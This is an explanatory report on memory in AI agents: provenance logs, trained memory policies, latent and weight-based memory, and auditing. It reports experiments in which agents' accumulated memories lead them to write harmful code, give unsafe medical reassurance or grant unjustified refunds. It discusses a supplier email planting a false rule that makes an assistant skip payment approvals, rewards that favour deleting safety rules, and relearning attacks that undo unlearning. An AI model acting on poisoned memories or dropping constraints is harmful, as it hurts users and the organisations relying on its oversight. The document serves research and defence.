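Shah and Kathrotia tested whether more detailed records make faults easier to trace. Their software records eight kinds of transfer, including loading memories into the context, writing a memory and consolidating several into one. For each memory write, it records the sources, the writer, the result of any check and a label for the authority behind the claim. For each consolidation, it also records which older entries the new one replaces or withdraws.

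They ran 240 simulated tasks and inserted a fault into half of them. The faults included a summary that dropped a user's constraint and a consolidated memory that overstated its source's authority. The software then followed the records backwards to find the exact step where the fault began:

| Records available | Faults traced to the correct step |
|---|---:|
| Standard trace of the agent's activity | 10.8% |
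| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% |
| Full records without links to sources | 48.3% |
| Full records without approvals and server identifiers | 65.0% |
| Full records without comparisons of rewritten text | 83.3% |

Links to sources mattered most, since removing them halved the success rate. But the researchers designed both the faults and the records meant to expose them, so unanticipated faults would probably be harder to trace.

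The experiment also doesn't replace a removal test. The researchers knew that each fault mattered because they had inserted it. In the accounts case, the links would lead from the payment to the supplier's email even if the assistant had ignored the note.

Microsoft publishes similar advice, without test results. It tells developers to log every time a system creates, reads, changes or deletes a memory, to track where each memory has spread, and to show users how memory influenced a particular response. An interface can easily list the memories the model received, but showing their influence would require something like the auditor's reruns.

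Microsoft has put part of this into practice. In June 2026, it reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office software, records memory updates in an organisation's audit logs, where security staff can search for them. The company says it aims to trace information from its source, through memory, to its influence on later interactions.

### Volume and privacy

The records in Shah and Kathrotia's tests averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers would produce about half a megabyte. A million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte. These figures exclude the full text that the records point to. For an agent that works from screenshots, keeping the images could add hundreds of megabytes or gigabytes per thousand transfers.

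Recording less saves space but can make it impossible to trace a memory back to its source. Shah and Kathrotia point out that a system has to keep the parts of a conversation that contributed to a memory for as long as it keeps the memory. Otherwise, the memory's link to its source points to missing text.

The log can be more sensitive than the memory it explains. The assistant's note is one sentence, but the log may contain the supplier's whole email, including names and bank details. Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing identifiers with coded values and keeping the full text in a separate store that is encrypted or open to only a few people.

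*Always-On Agents* notes that an append-only log also conflicts directly with a person's right to have data erased. The company could encrypt each message with its own key and destroy the key when someone makes a valid erasure request, much as Ameur and colleagues do for memories. If the supplier's employee had his email erased this way, the log would still show that note A came from message 2291, but the auditor could no longer check what the message said.

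## When the agent learns what to store

The auditor can trace the false note about small invoices to the moment when the accounts assistant wrote it. She may also want to know why the assistant saved that sentence and left out the supplier's name. How much she can find out depends on what controls the store's upkeep:

| What controls upkeep | Example | What an auditor can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The harness saves every message and deletes it after 14 days | The code |
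| A prompt | The harness tells the model to save lasting facts and lets it choose them | The instructions, but not how the model interpreted them |
| A trained policy | Training rewarded the model for saving notes that led to correct answers | The training data, the reward and the model's behaviour in tests |

MemGPT and the original Mem0 rely on prompts to manage memory. Hu and colleagues describe a shift from rules and prompts towards training, first for some memory operations and then for all of them. They point out that a model can seem to manage its own memory when it is only following a prompt.

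A learned memory policy is a tendency in the model's weights, such as merging similar notes. Learned contents are entries that an agent derives from its own experience, such as "Suppliers are happier when we pay quickly". An agent can have either without the other. Clearing the store removes the learned contents, but a model with a trained policy would refill it in the same way.

### Learning to edit a store

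Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-R1*, trained one model to maintain a store and another to answer questions from it. The first model, the memory manager, has the same four operations as the original Mem0 (add, update, delete or change nothing). Its training works like this:

1. Another model builds a temporary store from the earlier part of a conversation.
2. A model extracts facts from the next part, and the harness fetches related entries.
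3. The manager chooses an operation and writes any new text.
4. The answering model, whose weights stay fixed at this stage, uses the changed store to answer a question linked to that part of the conversation.
5. The manager receives a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the correct one, and 0 otherwise.
6. The training software makes the more successful operations more likely in future.

Nobody has to label the right operation, because the answer decides the reward. In one version, the manager makes several attempts from the same store, and the software compares their rewards. If attempt i earns reward r_i, its advantage is:

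A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / standard deviation

If one attempt in four succeeds, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure gets about −0.6. If every attempt earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero. Suppose the question is about a supplier's address, and one attempt deletes the company's approval rule while another keeps it. Both lead to the right answer, so training doesn't teach the manager to prefer either one.

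Training corrected a common mistake. In one conversation, Andrew said he had adopted a dog called Buddy, and later that he had adopted another called Scout. An untrained manager treated this as a contradiction, deleted Buddy and added Scout. The trained manager updated the entry to include both dogs.

Merging would be less helpful in the accounts case, where it could turn the company's rule and the supplier's claim into a single entry, "Every invoice needs a second approval, except those under 500 dollars". That entry would be harder to correct than two separate ones.

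Another of the paper's successful examples contains an error. Joanna is allergic to most reptiles and to furry animals, and she mentions that she has become allergic to cockroaches. The trained manager wrote that she is allergic to "most reptiles, including turtles and cockroaches". The reward penalises such an error only if it leads to a worse answer to a training question.

The results were good given that training used only 152 questions. On the LoCoMo conversations, with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, a language model judged 62.7% of the answers correct, compared with 45.7% for Mem0. But training the answering model alone raised the score from 47.8% to 62.7%, so a large part of the gain seems to come from using memories better rather than storing better ones.

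Yan and colleagues also trained a version to imitate GPT-5's choices. It scored 58.8% with Llama. With Qwen2.5 7B, another small model, it scored 61.1%, only slightly below the 61.5% reached with reinforcement learning. On LongMemEval, which was not used in training, one trained version of Qwen scored 57.8% and the other 47.4%, compared with 53.2% for the untrained system.

### Giving credit to an early decision

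Memory-R1's training questions concern the part of the conversation the manager has just processed, so its choices have an immediate effect. In real work, a note written in March may not matter until April. Lam and colleagues describe upkeep as a decision problem in which a note with a small drawback now can be worth writing if it helps enough later. It is hard to work out which earlier decision led to the later benefit.

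Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Memory*, trained a single model, AgeMem, to do a task and manage its own memory. It has six tools. Three of them add, update and delete entries in the long-term store. The others retrieve entries into the context window, summarise parts of the context, and filter out irrelevant messages. Each training run has three stages:

1. The model reads background information in a casual conversation and may save notes.
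2. The harness clears the context but keeps the store, then sends the model unrelated messages to distract it.
3. The harness asks a question that depends on the background information, and the model has to retrieve its notes and answer.

Clearing the context prevents the model from answering with text left over from the first stage. After several runs on the same question, the software calculates each run's advantage and assigns it to every step in that run. A note written in the first stage therefore receives credit for the answer in the third.

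This method is simple, but it rewards useful and useless steps equally. If the accounts assistant saved both the supplier's correct address and the false approval rule, then correctly answered a question about the address, training would reinforce both decisions. Over many runs, the useful habit should earn more reward on average, but training would discourage the harmful one only if some of the questions exposed its harm.

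Another problem is that comparing the final rewards of two runs can be unfair, as Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026) point out in *Memory-R2*. Runs that save different notes begin their later sessions with different stores. One run may lose an address in session 2, manage its memory perfectly in session 20 and still get a wrong answer at the end.

The method copies the store just before a session, reruns only that session several times from the copy, and compares the results. Any difference comes from what the model did in that session. To save computation, the method does this only for a random selection of sessions. It also keeps the reward for the whole run. Training starts with conversations of up to 8 sessions and moves on to 16 and then 32, because early mistakes spread and make long runs hard to learn from.

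AgeMem outperformed the other memory systems that Yu and colleagues tested. These are average scores out of 100 on five benchmarks, which include household tasks, science experiments and factual questions:

| Model | No memory | Best other system | AgeMem before reinforcement learning | AgeMem after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.1 | 37.1 | 33.4 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.0 | 45.7 | 45.6 | 54.3 |

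Yu and colleagues trained AgeMem on only one of the five benchmarks, a set of factual questions, but what it learned carried over to quite different tasks. However, both models are small, and they acknowledge that their tests are more controlled than long-term use by real people.

### What the rewards leave out

The three systems reward different things:

| System | What earns reward |
|---|---|
| Memory-R1 | An answer that exactly matches the correct one |
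| AgeMem | A correct answer, a short and well-managed context, useful entries, relevant retrieval, and updating or deleting something |
| Memory-R2 | An answer that shares words with the correct one, minus a penalty if the store grows too large |

None of these rewards directly checks whether an entry names its source, whether the speaker had authority, or whether a user's constraint is still in the store. AgeMem does check that key phrases, such as names and dates, remain in the context, but it takes those phrases from the final question. If an employee said in the first stage to wait for a manager, and the final question is about an invoice number, the agent can lose the instruction without a penalty.

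AgeMem's reward for upkeep is also crude. The formula gives the full amount for any update or deletion, right or wrong, although Yu and colleagues describe it as a reward for meaningful changes. An assistant that deleted the company's approval rule would earn the full reward. After training, Qwen3 4B made 0.22 deletions per task, up from almost none, but that count doesn't show how many were correct.

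Memory-R2's size penalty could teach a model to delete rules that seldom matter. The penalty applies once the store exceeds a set fraction of the conversation's length. If the conversation has 10,000 tokens and the store is over the limit, keeping a 15-token approval rule lowers the reward by 0.0015 times the penalty's weight. This is small, but if no training question depends on the rule, deleting it always scores slightly better. Du warns that learned forgetting could remove safety-critical information, and a reward like this one encourages such deletions.

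The harness can log what a trained policy saves and deletes, but finding out why is harder, as Du also points out. AgeMem has to write down its reasoning before each tool call, but an agent's own account is weak evidence of why it acted.

### How past successes reinforce themselves

An agent can also learn from experience while its weights stay fixed. Suppose a customer-service agent has ten past cases in its store. In six, it gave a refund and the customer rated it 5 out of 5, and in the other four, it gave no refund and the customer rated it 3.

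Before each new case, the harness retrieves the three cases with the highest ratings. All three involve refunds, so the agent gives another refund. The customer rates it 5, and the harness saves the case. If this continues, the store changes as follows:

| New customers | Cases with a refund | Cases without | Share with a refund |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| 10 | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| 90 | 96 | 4 | 96% |

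The agent never sees the four other cases again, so it can't learn from them. If the harness instead picks one case at random, with probability proportional to its rating, the bias toward refunds is weaker but remains. Refunds have 30 of the 42 rating points, so the agent copies a refund about 71% of the time, although refunds make up only 60% of its cases.

Every rating in the memory store may be honest. Perhaps the first six customers had received broken goods and deserved their money back. The ratings don't record that the goods were broken, so the agent also refunds a customer who has merely changed her mind. Soar's over-general rules similarly omit conditions that mattered. The ratings also omit the cost to the company. If suppliers rated the accounts assistant, it would probably get its best ratings for paying immediately without a second approval.

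### Tests of agents that learn from experience

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (September 2025) describes several experiments on this kind of learning. In one, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B fixed bugs in real software projects for three rounds and distilled its attempts into general strategies. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context:

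| | Refused | Attack succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Without the strategies | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With the strategies | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With the strategies and a warning | 66.9% | 13.1% |

The warning told the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, and to decide for itself. It helped, but the agent remained much less safe than it had been without the strategies.

The result is surprising because the strategies came from ordinary programming work. But the experiment compared an agent with strategies to one with no memory, so part of the change may come from the extra text rather than from what the agent had learned. In tests by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, routine notes alone also made agents less safe.

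The same researchers wrote 40 cases by hand about sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of actions and feedback, followed by a new request for which the most successful past action was wrong. In the history of one medical case, reassurance had been the most successful action. When a user then reported being shot, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

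Across seven models, 71.8% of responses were unsafe on average, and the warning reduced this to 51.4%. GPT-5 did best and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst. Without the histories, no model gave an unsafe response, so the histories caused the failures. But the researchers designed the histories to mislead, so the rates don't measure how often an agent would build up such a history by itself.

A simulation comes closer to answering that. A customer-service agent built on Qwen2.5 72B dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every tenth round. This is the agent that behaved safely until round 60 and then suddenly got worse. Its logs show that between rounds 50 and 60 it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then associated refunds with good ratings. One case was enough to change its behaviour, whereas in the invented refund example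 the preference grew gradually. But with only ten test requests, each one accounts for ten percentage points of the measured rate.

Agents can also store what they have learned as software tools, a form of procedural memory. In each of 25 pairs of tasks, the first task led an agent to write a tool, and the second let it reuse that tool where security mattered. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Some failures came from faulty tools and others from careless use of sound ones. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records. When the agent later used it on medical records, the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

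The researchers also tested models that had trained themselves. In Hu and colleagues' notation, this training changes π instead of m. In one method, Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. Every model tested became less safe after training on data it had generated, even though the data contained nothing openly harmful. Safety declined gradually in the two models that the researchers followed through 200 training steps.

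A self-trained agent for operating computers also began to follow harmful instructions that it had refused before training, and to click on phishing sites that it had avoided. Further safety training raised one Absolute Zero model's rate of safe answers only slightly, from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original level.

### Biased feedback and misleading memories

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of what happens when misleading memories receive approval. It has 108 questions on subjects such as health, finance and privacy, and 83 workflows in which an agent uses tools such as email. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the memories, and people reviewed them. Most misleading entries are largely accurate but omit a warning or generalise too far. For example, one might recommend a headache remedy without mentioning who shouldn't take it.

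Each case has three rounds with related requests, and the harness saves every response as a new memory. In half of the tests, a language model also plays a biased user who praises risky shortcuts and complains about caution. The researchers tried three setups:

- an ordinary prompt
- a prompt telling the model to examine its memories critically and reject unsafe advice
- the same safety prompt with a tool for correcting misleading memories, plus web search for the questions

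These are the shares of unsafe responses in the third round, averaged over the nine models in the published results:

| Setup | Questions | Questions, biased feedback | Workflows | Workflows, biased feedback |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary prompt | 75% | 86% | 84% | 90% |
| Safety prompt | 55% | 70% | 83% | 87% |
| Correction tool | 35% | 50% | 76% | 82% |

Biased feedback made the agents less safe in every setup. On the questions, the safety prompt helped considerably and the correction tool helped more, although web search may account for part of the tool's benefit. In the workflows, the prompt made almost no difference.

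The evidence that memory caused these failures is good for the questions but weak for the workflows. In the third round of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe responses 55% of the time with the misleading memories and 21% without them. The other two models in this comparison also did worse with memory.

Only two models attempted the workflows without memory. In the third round, one failed 89.2% of the time with and without memory, and the other failed slightly more often without it. Failures also increased from round to round without memory, so the later requests were probably harder. The rise over three rounds is therefore poor evidence that memory gradually corrupts an agent. Comparing results within the same round, with and without biased feedback, is more reliable.

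Xie and colleagues repeated some tests with A-MEM, an existing memory system. The correction tool again helped with the questions, but in the workflows without biased feedback it made the two models less safe in five of six comparisons. Such a tool only protects an agent that can tell which entries are wrong, and most models became worse at detecting misleading entries as the rounds went on.

These experiments show that many models follow misleading experience and that approval can make this worse. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice, because people or models wrote most of the misleading histories and simulated users gave the feedback. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may respond differently. Neither study tested Memory-R1 or AgeMem, so the results apply to learned contents and self-training, not to trained memory policies.

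### Possible remedies

Developers could protect some entries, such as approval rules, from any change by the agent. AgeMem's tool for deleting entries requires confirmation, but the model supplies that confirmation itself. To protect a rule, the harness has to refuse any request from the model to delete it. The closest test of this kind of protection is Chen's pinning, which preserved rules through compaction and eliminated violations in the main experiment. That test didn't include a trained policy or a history of rated successes. A protected rule might have less influence if the agent also retrieved dozens of highly rated cases that broke it.

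A harness could also review entries before saving them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* recommends running safety tests on any changed part of an agent before it takes effect, and having a person review changes to basic goals or safety constraints. The researchers did not test these measures. Reviewing entries one at a time could easily miss the refund problem, because each case describes a satisfied customer. Testing the whole store with a fixed set of requests, including some unjustified demands for refunds, would be better. The researchers who ran the 100-round simulation did a similar test every ten rounds, which is how they noticed the sudden change.

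Developers who train a model to manage its memory could reward it for keeping constraints. Some training runs could include a company rule early on and end with a request to break it, and the model would earn the reward only by following the rule. Memory-R1, AgeMem and Memory-R2 don't include such a reward. When Yu and colleagues removed AgeMem's rewards for managing memory and context and kept only the reward for correct answers, the quality of its stored memories fell from 0.533 to 0.479 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that extra rewards can influence what a model stores, but it doesn't show that they would preserve rules.

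If the model were rewarded for saving anything that sounded like a rule, it would learn to save the supplier's claim. So the training data would also need to include false rules from people without authority, with a reward for ignoring them.

The remaining option is rollback. *Your Agent May Misevolve* recommends keeping earlier versions of an agent and marking the ones known to be safe, but the researchers did not test this either. Restoring the simulated agent's store from round 50 would have removed the bad refund, along with any lessons stored after that round.

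In the invented refund example, restoring the original ten cases would not be enough, because the harness would retrieve the same three refunds for the next customer and the process would start again. The company would also have to change how the harness chooses cases or what the ratings measure. If a trained policy caused the problem, the developers would have to restore an earlier version of the model's weights or retrain it.

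## Memory held in vectors and model weights

An employee can still open the store and read a bad note that a trained policy has saved, but some agents keep their experience in forms that nobody can read. Hu and colleagues distinguish three forms of agent memory. Token-level memory consists of text or other separate units, like the assistant's note about small invoices. Latent memory consists of vectors, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it works. Parametric memory consists of changes to a model's weights. In latent or parametric memory, the supplier's suggestion could affect payments without being written down anywhere.

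### Why designers give up readable text

Language models compute with vectors, so a model that keeps written memories has to turn vectors into words when it saves a memory and turn the words back into vectors when it reads it. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that skip this step, argues that the conversion wastes time and loses detail. It wastes time because the model writes one token at a time, and many tokens only keep the sentence grammatical. It loses detail because the model has to choose each token from a fixed vocabulary. For example, a model that is unsure whether a rule applies has to pick a word such as "probably", whereas the numbers in a vector can vary by small degrees.

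Vectors are also easier to train than text. Training software can adjust the numbers in a vector slightly and calculate whether the final answer would improve, but it can't adjust a word by a small amount. With vectors, it can therefore train the part that writes the memory and the part that reads it together, using only the answers as a guide.

The drawback is that an auditor can't easily interpret the individual numbers in a vector, and there may be 4,096 of them. Limits counted in tokens also become much less effective. Eight vectors of that size, at 16 bits per number, can hold up to 524,288 bits. That is about 16 times the bound for the 2,000-token note, although a model probably couldn't use most of that capacity.

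### How MemGen generates a memory

Zhang, Fu and Yan (2025), in *MemGen*, added two small sets of trainable weights to a language model whose own weights stay fixed. One is the trigger, which chooses when to use memory, and the other is the weaver, which produces it:

1. The model writes its answer as usual.
2. At each comma, full stop or similar mark, the trigger examines the model's internal state and calculates a probability of pausing.
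3. If the model pauses, the weaver takes the same internal state and generates a short series of vectors, usually two, four or eight.
4. The software puts these vectors in front of the model's current internal states, and the model continues writing.

The weaver generates new vectors each time, so the vectors are working memory. Its weights are the long-term memory, which holds what the agent learned in earlier tasks. The researchers train the weaver on records of past tasks, either by having the agent imitate good examples or by rewarding successful attempts. They then freeze the weaver's weights and train the trigger, penalizing unnecessary pauses.

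On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, Qwen3 8B succeeded 58.9% of the time without memory and 79.0% with ExpeL, which stores lessons as text. The success rate was 85.6% with reinforcement learning on the model's weights and 90.6% with MemGen.

Keeping new learning in a separate part also protected older skills. The researchers trained a smaller model on four subjects in turn, ending with programming. During the programming stage, its score on school maths problems fell from 52.3% to 24.1% with ordinary training, but only from 55.7% to 53.7% with MemGen.

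### What people can learn from the vectors

Zhang, Fu and Yan tried to read the generated memories by forcing the vectors into words, and got strings of fragments such as "UPPORT", "eniable" and "certif". When they sorted the memories into clusters of similar vectors, many strings in a cluster shared an ending, such as "_pick". Memories from related tasks, such as two collections of programming problems, had similar vectors.

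These patterns don't reveal what a memory is about. In the published examples, the decoded memories for a question about an Andrew Lloyd Webber musical and one about a 1970s pop song began with the same string of fragments. An auditor who decoded the accounts assistant's memory before a payment might see the same string whether or not the supplier's email had influenced the weaver.

The researchers learned more by removing memories. They had the agent use a search tool to answer general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, and sorted its memories into four clusters. They then ran the agent again, with software discarding any memory the weaver produced close to the centre of a chosen cluster. People sorted the agent's failures into eight types, such as bad planning or a badly formatted answer.

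Removing one cluster substantially increased failures in planning and in combining several pieces of information. Removing another led to more errors with tools and formatting. The remaining two seemed to help the agent keep track of the task. For instance, the agent misunderstood requests more often when one of them was removed. Removing that cluster also harmed planning, so the clusters' roles overlapped.

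An auditor could conclude from such a test that a group of vectors affects a certain kind of behaviour. If discarding a cluster made the accounts assistant ask for second approvals more often, that would be evidence that those vectors contributed to the skipped approvals. She still wouldn't know which past task had shaped them, or whether the lesson came from a manager or a supplier. The evidence would be stronger if she discarded the same number of memories at random and found a smaller effect. Zhang, Fu and Yan don't describe this comparison.

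She can run a simpler test with more confidence. MemGen leaves the main model's weights unchanged, so she can switch off the weaver and rerun the payment as a baseline without memory. Comparing the two runs shows whether the agent's stored experience as a whole made a difference.

### How Titans changes its weights while reading

MemGen's weaver changes only when developers train it. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a Google Research design in which part of the model keeps learning as it reads. The model has three parts. Attention, which language models use to relate words to one another, serves as short-term memory and covers a limited stretch of recent text. A small neural network serves as long-term memory. A set of vectors, fixed after training, holds general knowledge about the task.

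In one version, the model processes a long text in segments. For each segment, it retrieves related information from the memory network, puts it before the segment, and applies attention to both. It then uses the result to update the memory network's weights.

To make an update, the model turns each piece of input, x_t, into a key, k_t, and a value, v_t. The key is a cue, and the value is what the memory should return for that cue. The error is the squared distance between what the memory returns and what it should return:

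ℓ = ‖M(k_t) − v_t‖²

The memory's weights, M, then change in two steps:

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t

The gradient, ∇ℓ, shows how the error would grow if each weight changed, so subtracting it reduces the error. Behrouz and colleagues treat a large gradient as a sign of surprise, because the input differs greatly from what the memory expected. The other terms control how much the memory changes:

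- θ_t sets how strongly the new input changes the memory.
- η_t is the momentum, which carries over part of the previous change. Text that follows a surprising passage can then enter the memory even if it isn't surprising itself.
- α_t is the decay. At 0 the memory keeps everything, and at 1 it loses everything it held before.

The model calculates all three from the input, using rules it learned in training. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) illustrates surprise with a picture of a banana peel in a financial report. A supplier's sentence about skipping approvals would probably be more surprising than another routine invoice, so this kind of memory might store it more strongly. The same article describes a variant, YAAD, that reacts less to isolated oddities such as typing errors. That might weaken the memory of a single false claim, but it could equally weaken the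 memory of a single correction from a manager.

### A memory with one number

The auditor's difficulty is easiest to see in a version of Titans without momentum or decay, in which the whole memory is one number, M. It starts at 0, the error is (Mk − v)² and the step, θ, is 0.25. The gradient is 2k(Mk − v), so each update is:

new M = M − 0.25 × 2k(Mk − v)

Let the key k = 1 stand for "small invoice". A value of v = 1 means the invoice needs a second approval, and v = 0 means it doesn't. The assistant first reads the company's rule (k = 1, v = 1). The gradient is −2, so M rises from 0 to 0.5. It then reads the supplier's email (k = 1, v = 0). The gradient is now 1, so M falls to 0.25.

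The final value contains neither the company's rule nor the supplier's claim. With k = 1, every update moves M halfway towards the new value, and many pairs of records end at the same place:

| First value | M after it | Second value | M after it |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A single record with the value 0.5 also gives 0.25. An auditor who finds 0.25 therefore can't tell how many records the assistant read, what they contained or whether the company's rule was among them. M also depends on the order of the records, and would have ended at 0.5 if the assistant had read the supplier's email before the company's rule.

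A real memory network has many more weights and can keep many associations distinct, so the auditor might recover the supplier's claim by querying it with the right key. But she would have to guess the key, and the answer would not include a name or a date.

### Whether Titans retains what it reads

Behrouz and colleagues at Google report that Titans can find information in texts of more than two million tokens, but their models are small, with at most 760 million weights. They had not released their code when Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, built a smaller version from the published description. Including the memory network raised this version's score on a film recommendation test from 0.34 to 0.43, out of a maximum of 1.

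Di Nepi and colleagues also tested whether the model could keep learning after training. They fixed all the other weights and let only the memory network change as the model processed new articles. After 50 passes, its accuracy at filling in missing words had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and it slowly fell with further passes. They suggest that the fixed parts kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory.

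This result casts doubt on how much an agent would improve from updating such a memory alone. It is weaker evidence about what carries over between tasks, because the test measured general skill at a language task. A memory could retain one supplier's claim about approvals without making the assistant better at its job.

### Clearing the state or keeping it

Researchers often call weights that change during a task "fast weights." These act as working memory if the software restores the memory network's starting weights at the end of each task. The supplier's email may then influence the rest of the March task, but nothing in the network carries it into April.

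If the software keeps the changed weights, the network also becomes a long-term store. The same weights then contain traces of the current email and every earlier task, so the two kinds of memory are no longer separate. The harness also receives no entry it could reject or label with a source. Decay can't replace a reset, because the model calculates α_t itself and the value may not reach 1 when a task ends.

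| What the system keeps | How long it lasts | Effect on the separation |
|---|---|---|
| MemGen's generated vectors | Until the software discards them, normally within the task | Preserved |
| MemGen's weaver | Until developers retrain or remove it | Developers can still choose which tasks it learns from |
| Titans memory, restored after each task | One task | Preserved |
| Titans memory, kept between tasks | Indefinitely, unless decay erases it | Removed |
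| Further training of the whole model | Until developers restore older weights | Removed once training is complete |

MemGen's developers train the weaver on a batch of past tasks, so they could remove the supplier's email before training begins. A Titans memory, by contrast, learns from the email as soon as the model reads it.

The memory products covered in earlier sections, such as Claude Code's auto memory, Mem0 and Zep, store text or facts outside the model. Google's December 2025 article on Titans reports benchmark results and names no product that uses it. MemGen's published tests used models with at most eight billion weights, so the evidence about both designs comes from fairly small research models.

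### Rebuilding and comparing memories

With a log of everything fed into the memory, the company could recover some of the lost evidence. In the one-number example, it could reset M to 0 and replay the log without the supplier's email. M would end at 0.5 instead of 0.25. This would remove the email's claim, and the difference of 0.25 would measure the claim's effect. To do the same with a real network, the company would need the original starting weights, the same software and the same order of records.

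The replay also has to leave out anything derived from the email, such as the assistant's note that it skipped a second approval "as usual". Replaying takes longer as the history grows, because the model has to read everything again. A checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, lets the company start the replay from the day before the email instead of from the beginning. Without the log, the company can use a checkpoint only for an ordinary reset.

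Checkpoints also let an auditor compare the assistant's behaviour at different times. She could give the versions from before and after 12 March the same small invoices, run each version many times and count the skipped approvals. A clear difference would show that something the assistant learned that day affected how often it skips approvals. But if it read forty emails on 12 March, she would need further replays to find which one caused the change.

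The comparison has to cover more than payments, because learning in one area can affect another. When Zhang, Fu and Yan trained MemGen on programming problems, a small model's score on competition maths rose from 36.6% to 54.2%. Harmful changes can spread too, and the self-trained models in *Your Agent May Misevolve* became less safe after learning from harmless data. An auditor who tests only invoices could miss a new fault in how the assistant handles personal records.

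An auditor can also examine a memory with a probe, a small program trained to predict a fact from a model's vectors, such as whether the agent is working on an invoice or a contract. This might work on MemGen's vectors, since memories from different kinds of work form separate groups. To detect a false approval rule, however, the auditor would need examples of memories with and without such a rule. Even an accurate probe would show only that the vectors contain the information, not whether the model uses it or who supplied it.

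Checkpoints and removal tests mainly help the auditor answer questions about cause. She still needs the log to establish a memory's origin, and she can read its contents only if the system stores or produces text.

### Searching vectors but retrieving text

Some designs use vectors to search and still give the model readable text. In *Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval* (2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe LatentGraphMem, which answers questions about long documents:

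1. A small model reads the document in overlapping chunks and extracts facts in three parts, such as "small invoices | need | no second approval". It keeps at most 150.
2. It converts each fact into a vector.
3. A second small model converts the question into a vector, scores every fact against it and selects up to 30.
4. The software writes out the selected facts as text, and a larger model answers using only those facts and the question.

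In one example, the question was which of two documentaries came out first. LatentGraphMem retrieved the years 1993 and 2003 and answered correctly. MemGen answered incorrectly and gave no checkable evidence.

The researchers compared average accuracy on three sets of questions. "No memory" means that the model read the document directly:

| Model | No memory | MemGen | LatentGraphMem |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
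| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 52.1% | 44.0% | 56.1% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 50.7% | 49.6% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 54.7% | 54.6% | 63.3% |

Readable evidence therefore didn't reduce accuracy here, and it added little time. On documents of 6,000 to 10,000 tokens, LatentGraphMem took about 12 to 14 seconds per question, compared with 9 to 16 for MemGen. Text also made the memory easier to move between models. The same trained LatentGraphMem modules worked with all three models, whereas MemGen's weaver has to match the model that uses its vectors.

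These results may not apply to an agent with months of experience. The test documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the system built a memory from one document to answer questions about it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not extended the design to interactive work.

The main advantage for an auditor is that she can read everything the memory contributed to the answer. But she can't easily explain why the system chose those 30 facts over others, because the choice depends on trained vectors. The facts also have no field for their source, so the harness would have to attach a message number to each one.

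MemGen can also work with a text store, but it converts the text into vectors before the main model uses it. Using lessons from ExpeL this way raised SmolLM3 3B's success rate on ALFWorld from 36.2% to 45.6%. When the weaver could also use what it had learned in training, the rate rose to 75.9%. An auditor could read the retrieved lessons but not what the weaver learned in training, which accounted for most of the improvement.

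### Removing information from weights

If the supplier's rule has entered the main model's weights, the surest remedy is to retrain the model without it, but this is often too expensive for a large model. Developers can instead try unlearning, which is further training intended to make a model lose particular information while keeping its other abilities.

Unlearning often hides information without removing it. Researchers test for this with relearning attacks, training the model briefly on a small amount of related material to see whether the lost knowledge returns. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 evaluation by Deeb and Roger that found recovery rates above 88% for leading methods. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites another evaluation that found unlearning about as easy to undo as ordinary safety training.

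One possible reason, also described in the survey, is that a common unlearning method leaves the model in a state where even small changes to its weights can restore the old behaviour. Some researchers therefore simulate the most damaging small changes during unlearning and train the model to withstand them.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* proposes altering weaker patterns in a model's internal vectors as well as the strongest ones. Existing methods mostly alter the strongest patterns, and relearning easily reverses those changes, but changes to the weaker patterns largely survive the attack. In a test on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, models treated this way recovered markedly less of that knowledge and kept their general abilities. The result suggests that unlearning can become more reliable, but withstanding the attacks in one set of tests doesn't prove that the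 information is gone.

An agent that keeps training on its own work might relearn what was removed, even without an attacker. For example, it might train on April's records of the small invoices it paid with one approval.

Developers who store experience separately from the main model, as MemGen does in its weaver, can delete that part and return to the unchanged main model. This option is cruder but more dependable, and like any reset, it also erases the useful lessons.
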